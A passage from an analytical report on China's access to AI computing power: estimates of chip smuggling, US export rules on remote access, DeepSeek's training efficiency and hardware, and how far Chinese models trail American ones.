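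This simple version comes close to Epoch AI's own result for the supply end, a median of 530,000 with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It also shows why the interval is so wide. Raising the assumed accuracy of the reporting from 61 to 94 percent increases the total by about half, while lowering the detection rate from 80 to 10 percent multiplies it by eight.

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess of about 25 percent draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because diverting chips also involves financial fraud, and because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals. The analogy is loose, and a few very large cases can quickly change the estimates. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000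 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer in that case long before the indictment, so other large investigations could be under way without anyone outside government knowing.

The second count is based on sales by vendors inside China, where reselling these chips is legal. Vendors advertise, so reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. For example, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. About 82 percent of smuggled chips probably pass through such vendors, and other buyers import the rest themselves, so the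 total would be about 146,000 chips (120,000 ÷ 0.82). For both years together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined estimate gives more weight to the supply count, but its median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. This is because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval to between 290,000 and 1.6 million, so its lower end is higher than either count's. The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two counts are independent. Several cases appear in both, so the true range is probably somewhat wider.

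### How the estimates compare

Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China in 2024. ChinaTalk added its own figure for 2025 to theirs.

| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100e | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
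| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

For the two years combined, Epoch AI counts 23 percent more chips than ChinaTalk but 47 percent more computing power. The gap in computing power is larger because the two estimates also differ on which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the Financial Times described as the most sought-after and most widely available on the Chinese market.

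The three estimates look more alike than independent ones would, because ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took most of its assumptions about vendors from CNAS.

Trade records offer a check that doesn't depend on reporters or prosecutors. In separate work, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The figures include ordinary servers, and two countries' records of the same trade seldom match, partly because goods that pass through a third country can be classified differently. Still, bookkeeping differences alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of restricted servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e. That amount is within all the estimates for the two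 years, so the trade data make large-scale smuggling more believable but don't narrow the range much.

If smuggling brought in 660,000 H100e, it would have given China about as much computing power as the American laboratory xAI owned at the end of 2025, and more than the 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk thinks China had bought legally from foreign companies. The usable computing power may be lower, because Nvidia would not service a large cluster built from smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well Chinese engineers can repair them on their own.

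### The Supermicro charges

In March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people at Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse them of helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China and of deceiving a US inspector, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). Supermicro suspended the three, and its shares fell 20 percent the next day.

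The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that allegedly went to a front company, which the indictment calls Company-1. By Epoch AI's reading, the indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth, or about 29,000 H100e of computing power, reached China in April and May 2025. It also alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went on to China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion, or 70,000 to 141,000 H100e. A conviction would not necessarily settle which figure is right, since prosecutors can prove the crime without proving the full number of chips.

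The United States has brought several other cases. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants under the Trump administration in six investigations of alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four smaller cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Prosecutors charged 11 people in those cases, two of whom had pleaded guilty. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities recently arrested the owner of a California technology company, accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

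### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, is weaker and consists mainly of a mismatch between two counts. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites found servers holding about 86,000. Epoch AI's table lists the remaining 50,000. These chips may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage, in transit, or at a site that nobody inspected. Epoch AI's simulation allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

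American and Singaporean officials have been investigating Megaspeed. The US Department of Justice says the American investigation began in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents, working with Singaporean officers, inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in what it calls a criminal investigation. In its statement, the department did not mention any charges against Megaspeed.

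Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police have investigated whether anybody made false declarations about where the servers were going. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs says that the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia and that the police wanted to know whether they had gone further. In February 2026, the police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence involving the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating six other people and Megaspeed itself.

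The ministry's account also suggests why the detection rate could be low. Singapore's police could not tell from local declarations where the servers went, and needed records from the United States and the destination countries. They sought information about Supermicro, which had supplied servers relevant to the case, and say the company cooperated only to a limited extent. Repeated requests to US authorities since September 2025 had produced little. The police had a named suspect and an impounded passport but could not trace the servers in a year, so smugglers who are not under suspicion are probably less likely to be caught.

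Accounts differ on how hard Washington pressed the case. The New York Times reported that Commerce's investigation stalled after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. A week later, the two US departments issued their joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, but they did not say which reports they meant, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) notes. Malaysia denied having cleared the company. Its trade ministry said that Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate imports servers for its own use in data centres it rents there, according to Tan (2026) in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

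Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Evertiq reports that the company has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips, which could be better evidence of whether any are missing than the statements of four governments and companies.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department did not say in the rule that any diversion had occurred. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers, who now need a licence and face a presumption of denial.

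### Smuggled memory

Smugglers also bring in HBM. The evidence for this is much weaker than for whole chips, because Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled memory in 2026 is based on two distributors' revenue. Huawei would need about 400,000 stacks to make that many chips, assuming four stacks per chip and a fifth of packages failing.

Those 80,000 chips equal only 40,000 H100e, which is small compared with the estimates for smuggled processors. Smuggling finished chips could bring in more computing power than smuggling memory. Eight stacks of HBM are enough for two 950DTs, which together equal one H100, while a single Nvidia B300 with the same amount of memory equals 2.3. But smuggled HBM can be used with logic dies that SMIC can already produce, and Huawei supports the resulting chips.

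### Renting chips outside China

Renting was lawful because US export rules cover goods, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not regard computing capacity as any of these. The bureau said so in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could still rent time on one at a data centre in Malaysia.

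Washington has tried several times to restrict foreigners' use of controlled chips through the cloud. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included limited steps, and a bill passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a revised version, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over such use. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

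ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could have access to about 1,026,000 H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is more than it estimates for any other source of Chinese computing power, including all Chinese chipmakers combined. The estimate starts with clusters that Chinese companies are known to have built or commissioned. These include a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, which is the largest single uncertainty, and projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk then adds ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, based partly on tender documents, and scales up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals.

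The multiplier plays the same role as the detection rate in the smuggling estimates, and the evidence for it is no better. All four major American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers. The total also measures the computing power Chinese companies could access, and they can use a rented chip only while the lease lasts. But the chips abroad include Nvidia's newest models, which are far more powerful than anything Chinese companies can buy legally at home.

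A ChinaTalk article says this computing power is probably not useful for training large models because of latency, the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. A reader commented under the article that latency is no obstacle to training, but that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are.

Latency is probably not a serious obstacle to training AI models in data centres abroad. The chips exchange data constantly during training, but they can all be in the same building. Only the training text has to be sent there and the finished model sent back. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a text collection of 60 terabytes would take about 13 hours to send, and a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 13 minutes. A delay of a twentieth of a second makes no practical difference to either. Latency would matter if engineers tried to combine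 chips in Malaysia with chips in China for a single training run. The million H100e are scattered over many sites, so they can't work as one cluster, but a single large site can still train a model. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Chinese companies do use data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand for training.

Data restrictions are less of a barrier for public internet text than for Chinese users' records. They probably encourage companies to train models abroad and then run them in China for Chinese customers. Beijing's instruction to keep Nvidia hardware in overseas operations also encourages this.

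### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that covers both smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. It took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Unusually, the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Straits Times describes the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

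The part aimed at smuggling requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them, according to Morrison Foerster. This could give American cloud companies an advantage over their competitors in Thailand, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026).

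The part aimed at renting applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the H100,

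1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units

so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Counted at its faster 4-bit rate, a B300 has 54,000 units, and about 220 of them, or three racks, would reach it. Operators can't avoid it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among data centres that they run as a single system, because the rule adds such sites together. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies have access to more than 1,300 times the threshold.

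The rule controls what happens to the chips and does not clearly ban renting itself. Wiley concludes that it narrows the Bureau's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. The rule also depends on what the seller knows about a data centre's customers. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable, so the rule may face challenges.

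Nvidia went further than the rule required. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told their customers about the halt, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), and it was unclear whether it would continue once the companies had worked out how to comply. While it lasts, the halt keeps new chips from all buyers in those countries, including smugglers and data centres with Chinese tenants. Chinese companies can keep using the chips already installed there, at least until the February deadline.

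## DeepSeek and training with less computing power

DeepSeek, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous for training strong models on few chips. It publishes its methods, so American laboratories can use them on far more chips than China has. By most measures from 2026, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by four to eight months. DeepSeek probably still trains mainly on Nvidia chips and uses Huawei's mostly to run finished models.

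### Three savings in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, the slowed-down Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes performance comparable to that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models at the time.

The largest saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5 percent, for any one token. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only a few of them. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven routing during training, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score. It lowers the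 correction after any training step in which the expert received too many tokens and raises it after any step in which the expert received too few.

The second saving is in attention memory. A language model stores a record of every earlier token in a conversation, which it consults whenever it writes a new one. V3 compresses this record to 576 numbers per token in each layer, while a common design stores 2,048. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes instead of 32. The compression helps with decode, where memory is the bottleneck, and so with serving users and reinforcement learning. It does little to reduce the computing needed for the main training run.

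V3 also does most of its training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. An H800 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and they use half as much memory and network bandwidth. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so small numbers tend to round to zero. DeepSeek therefore gives each small block of numbers its own scale and keeps the most sensitive steps at higher precision. It was the first laboratory to show publicly that this works for a very large model.

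The H800's slow links could have wasted much of this, because experts on different chips constantly exchange data. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that chips send the data for one batch while they process another, which eliminates nearly all of the waiting.

### What the $5.6 million covers

A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

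The model uses each active parameter for one multiplication and one addition when it processes a token, and for about twice as much arithmetic when it works out how to correct the parameter. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much computation. It would probably also have performed better, so the real reduction is less than 18-fold.

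The run took 2.66 million chip-hours, so each H800 averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. Even with the team's careful engineering, that was only 17 percent of the chip's 8-bit peak.

Two further stages brought the total to 2.79 million chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the famous figure of about $5.6 million.

The technical report states that this sum covers only the final run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The sum also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. At $25,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost $51 million before servers and networking. The last stage of training, which teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions, took only 5,000 chip-hours, partly because V3 learned to reason from the outputs of another DeepSeek model, R1. The sum doesn't include the cost of training R1.

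The $5.6 million is therefore a fair estimate of what it would cost to repeat the run for someone who already had the training method. People often mistakenly compare it with an American company's whole research budget.

### Which chips trained V4

After R1 came out in January 2025, Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia to Huawei. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for R1's successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, The Decoder's summary of a *Financial Times* report. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascends for running models. SiliconANGLE (2025) relays complaints from that time about unstable Ascend chips and slow links between them.

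Chip failures disrupt training much more than serving. When a chip fails in a serving cluster, a few users have to wait. In a training run, all the chips work on the same calculation, so one fault can stop every one of them. If each chip failed once in 1,000 days, a run on 4,000 chips would stop four times a day. Training can also go wrong when the hardware works. DeepSeek had notable trouble with sudden jumps in the error rate while training its next large model, V4, and the jumps recurred even after it went back to an earlier point in the run. On unfamiliar chips, engineers would first have to find out whether the model or the hardware caused the problem.

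DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, in two sizes. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as V3's. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token.

News reports disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek trained it on Huawei's Ascend chips, avoiding Nvidia's supply chain entirely. Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips.

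DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the pre-training in detail but doesn't name the chips, whereas the V3 report gave the exact number and type used for V3. But the programs it describes rely on features that Nvidia introduced with the H100, and DeepSeek's engineers checked their results bit for bit against programs written in CUDA. They also wanted identical results in pre-training, later training and serving, so the same Nvidia programs presumably ran in all three. They tested a method of exchanging data between experts on Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, and the gains they report there are for serving and for generating answers during reinforcement learning. Nvidia chips most likely did nearly all of V4-Pro's training and much of V4-Flash's.

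| Model | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (2024) | Nvidia H800 | Nvidia H800 |
| R2 (2025) | Failed on Ascend | Not released |
| V4-Pro (2026) | Undisclosed, probably Nvidia | Nvidia and Ascend |
| V4-Flash (2026) | Partly Ascend, the rest probably Nvidia | Nvidia and Ascend |
| V5 (planned) | Reportedly Ascend 950 | Not announced |

A shortage of Ascend chips can't explain this. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 CloudMatrix 384 systems. Ten of them could have pre-trained V4-Pro in about three and a half months if each 910C sustained 35 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, the share that V3's training rate on the H800 works out to. Problems with reliability and software are more likely explanations.

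Huawei's own researchers have trained large models entirely on Ascends. In May 2025 they reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 chips at 30 percent of the chips' peak performance, and said it performed about as well as R1. Training large models on Ascends is therefore possible, at least for the company that makes them. But Pangu models have not been among China's leading models, and *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel 2026) observes that Huawei still lacks a frontier laboratory to prove that its chips can train such models.

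According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team post-trained V4's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs in June 2026 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team adjusted all the model's parameters, so it had to solve many of the problems of running a huge model across many chips. But post-training usually takes much less computing power than pre-training. It took 0.2 percent of the total computing power used to train V3, though laboratories now use far more for it. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still describes Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

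Serving is going better. In December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours of live traffic, requests averaged 98,000 input tokens and the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first word. If V4.1 Flash is the same size as V4-Flash, one Ascend 950 running at peak speed would need 2.5 seconds to process an input that long. The system was faster mostly because it had already processed and stored most of the text. The figures are good evidence that Ascends can handle a commercial service, but they don't show how many chips it needs.

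DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips, with the Ascend 950 as the core hardware (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the report to unnamed industry sources quoted in a Chinese newspaper. Shan and Patel think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. V5 would be the first real test of whether a leading Chinese laboratory can train its main model on Chinese chips.

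### What V4 saves

V4-Pro uses only 3 percent of its parameters for each token, compared with V3's 5.5 percent. It saves even more on long texts. The model alternates between two kinds of attention layer:

1. One kind merges every four tokens into a single entry and consults only the 1,024 entries that look most relevant.
2. The other merges every 128 tokens into one entry and consults all of them.

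For a text of a million tokens, the first kind chooses 1,024 entries out of 250,000, and the second reads about 7,800. At that length, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the arithmetic per token and 10 percent of the attention memory that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needs. DeepSeek says this memory is about 2 percent of what a common design would need.

These savings help China, which is short of HBM. When each conversation takes up less memory, a chip can serve more users at once and produce more words each time it fetches the model's parameters. V4 also stores its experts as 4-bit numbers, which take up half the space of 8-bit ones. The attention record is now small enough for DeepSeek to keep on disk, so it doesn't have to process the same document twice. It charges 120 times less for input it has already stored.

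V4's experts also need less from the network than Huawei provides. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that a chip can hide all the data exchange between experts behind its arithmetic as long as

arithmetic rate ÷ network bandwidth ≤ 6,144 operations per byte

An Ascend 950 that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs about 163 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth. The 950DT can send about 1,000 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek advises chip designers to stop adding bandwidth once a chip has as much as it needs. For this kind of model, much of Huawei's advantage in networking brings little benefit, and Huawei might do better to spend the money and power on arithmetic or memory.

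### Whether efficiency replaces chips

V3 led many commentators to conclude that clever methods had made export controls pointless. What a laboratory can train depends on both chips and methods:

effective computing power = computing power × efficiency

If a new method triples efficiency and only DeepSeek has it, DeepSeek gains as much as if it had tripled its chips. Once DeepSeek publishes the method, a laboratory with ten times as many chips can also triple its effective computing power, restoring its tenfold lead. DeepSeek published the designs of V3 and V4 along with the models. Leading American laboratories publish much less, so methods probably flow more from China to the United States than the other way.

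Prices suggest that American companies are about as efficient as DeepSeek. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model of similar ability. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive (CAISI 2026). Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to efficiency. But if DeepSeek had methods that others lacked, V4-Pro's price advantage should be larger and more consistent.

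Serving users also takes computing power. V4-Pro uses about 98 billion operations to read or write a token, a third of what it took to train on one. Serving will have used as much arithmetic as pre-training once users have put 99 trillion tokens through the model, or about a billion requests of the length DeepSeek reported in December if none of the text is already stored. Serving matches pre-training in chip-hours even sooner, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when they generate tokens.

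The computing power used for experiments is harder to measure. Laboratories try many ideas at small scale before committing to a large run, and those with more chips can try more ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that the gap with OpenAI was even wider.

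A single training run is small compared with the capacity of DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is mainly for running models. If the centre's 160,000 Ascend 950DTs achieved the same share of their peak speed as the H800s that trained V3, they could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about four days.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training computation and proposes using more to fix this. Shan and Patel write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

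The better argument for efficiency is that a follower doesn't need to match the leader, only to stay close. Suppose that better methods triple efficiency every year and that laboratories quadruple the computing power of their largest runs. Effective computing power then grows twelvefold a year. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power, using the same methods, reaches any given level

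ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

later, or about 11 months. A tenfold shortage of chips thus costs less than a year, because the whole field is moving so fast. The follower can also skip the leader's failed experiments, which should shorten the delay further.

In this calculation, shared efficiency gains shorten the lag in months but leave the ratio of computing power unchanged. At these growth rates, each halving of China's relative computing power would add a little over three months to the lag. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's to halve between 2026 and 2027.

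### How far behind Chinese models are

Several organisations have estimated the lag in months. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. CAISI tested V4-Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, some of them secret. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on hacking tasks. The table also includes DeepSeek's own estimate.

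| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | V4-Pro and US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, 2026 | 3 to 6 months |

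The second row is relevant because the best open-weight models are now Chinese. AISI found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap on hacking tasks seems to have narrowed.

CAISI's result depends on which tests it counts. V4-Pro nearly matches OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on public tests of mathematics and science, such as 96 percent against 99 on one mathematics competition. It does much worse on tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. On a secret programming test that CAISI built, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a partly secret test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46 and 79. CAISI combines the results with a statistical model from educational testing:

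chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It then expresses ability in points, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4-Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time.

CAISI is part of a government that wants its export controls to look effective, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. A more serious concern is that CAISI weights five subjects equally, even though V4-Pro's scores in two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, each come from a single benchmark. Those are two of the model's worst results, and a different weighting could easily give a lag of six months.

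The same pattern appeared in July 2026, when the Beijing laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages, as judged by the evaluation company Arena. A week later, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found K3 well behind the best American models in hacking tests. When asked to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5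 for the best American models. K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2, released about a month earlier, which completed 11.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. Percentages like these are a poor guide when models are near the top of a test. The mathematics scores above, 96 and 99, differ by three points, but GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem are about four times as high as the other model's (99 ÷ 1 compared with 96 ÷ 4).

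A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable summary of these measures, with the higher end more likely for difficult tasks that take many steps. All of them compare released models, so they leave out any unreleased models on either side. Most also date from the middle of the year. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

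### Learning from American models' outputs

Distillation is an ordinary technique in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's reasoning on to V3. For V4, it trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then distilled them into a single model. The dispute is about Chinese laboratories that distil American models without permission. According to The Decoder, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models.

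Distillation lets a laboratory benefit, at relatively little cost, from computing power that a stronger model's owner paid for. At the $25 per million output tokens that Tom's Hardware gives for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 10 billion tokens of worked answers would cost $250,000. Those answers would contain only 0.03 percent as much text as V4-Pro's pre-training data, but they would show step by step how a stronger model solves hard problems. To produce such answers itself, a laboratory would first need a model that good and many chips to run it on.

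If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation, they would be further behind on their own than a lag of four to eight months suggests. They would also find it hard to get ahead, since they would have to wait for the next release of the models they distill.

K3's uneven results fit the accusation, because a distilled model should do best on the kinds of task that its makers collected answers for. But the results would look much the same if Moonshot had concentrated on popular benchmarks, or had lacked the chips for long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart using test scores alone. If American companies block large-scale copying, the next few Chinese releases should provide better evidence. If Chinese models then fall several more months behind while China's supply of chips holds steady, that would suggest that Chinese labs had relied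 heavily on distillation to keep up.

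## How quickly each lost capability was rebuilt

China has recovered fastest in AI models, which trail the best American ones by months, and slowest in lithography machines, which are probably more than ten years from volume production. In chips and memory it is roughly three to five years behind. Chinese companies have access to about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, but they rent more than a third of that abroad. Huawei's output isn't growing fast enough to change China's position much before 2030. The controls have very probably reduced China's computing power so far, although they have also helped its toolmakers and chip designers.

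### Seven capabilities compared

| Capability | Cut off | First domestic substitute | Volume production | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-class logic | 2020, for Huawei | 2022 | 2023 for phones, about 2025 for AI chips | Five years behind TSMC at the same stage |
| Denser logic | 2019, with EUV machines | Late 2025 (N+3) | 2026 for AI chips | Half the density of Nvidia's newest chips |
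| EUV machines | 2019 | Early 2025, a prototype that has made no chips | 2037–2039 (forecast) | 17 to 19 years, on that forecast |
| HBM | December 2024 | August 2026, trial runs of HBM3E | 2027 (planned) | Three to five years |
| AI chips | October 2022 | 2023 (Ascend 910B) | 2025 with many foreign parts | Three to four years per chip; under 4 percent of Nvidia's output |
| Chip software | October 2022, with Nvidia's best chips | 2018 (CANN) | January 2024, first large model trained only on Chinese chips | Years behind CUDA |
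| AI models | October 2022, with Nvidia's best chips | December 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) | Immediate | Four to eight months |

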